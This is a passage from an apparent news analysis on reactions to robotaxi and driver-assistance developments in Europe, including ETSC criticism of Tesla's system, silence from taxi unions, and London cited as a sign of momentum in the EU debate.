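The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, was the clearest critic, but it criticised Tesla's system rather than robotaxis. It warned that drivers may rely too much on software they are supposed to supervise, and it objected to the Commission's technical committee meeting in private. The concern about over-reliance also applies to London's safety drivers, although they are trained and paid to stay attentive.

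No European taxi federation or transport union appears to have commented publicly on the declaration or the London launch. Taxi drivers had little reason to oppose the declaration, which changed no law and was mostly about other vehicles, but bus and lorry drivers had more at stake.

People following the EU debate cited London mainly as a sign of momentum. "London is ready, Madrid too," de Tréglodé said in June, and he thought commercial service might begin by 2027. Uber mentioned its London launch when it announced the Madrid permit. Verne named the UK and Germany as its next markets and was discussing permits with 11 cities in the EU, the UK and the Middle East.

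There is no sign that EU officials used London as a model. The Commission's two June announcements don't mention it, and no minister is known to have cited Britain's permit law when more countries signed the declaration in September. By then, officials could look within the EU, to Zagreb, for a driverless example.
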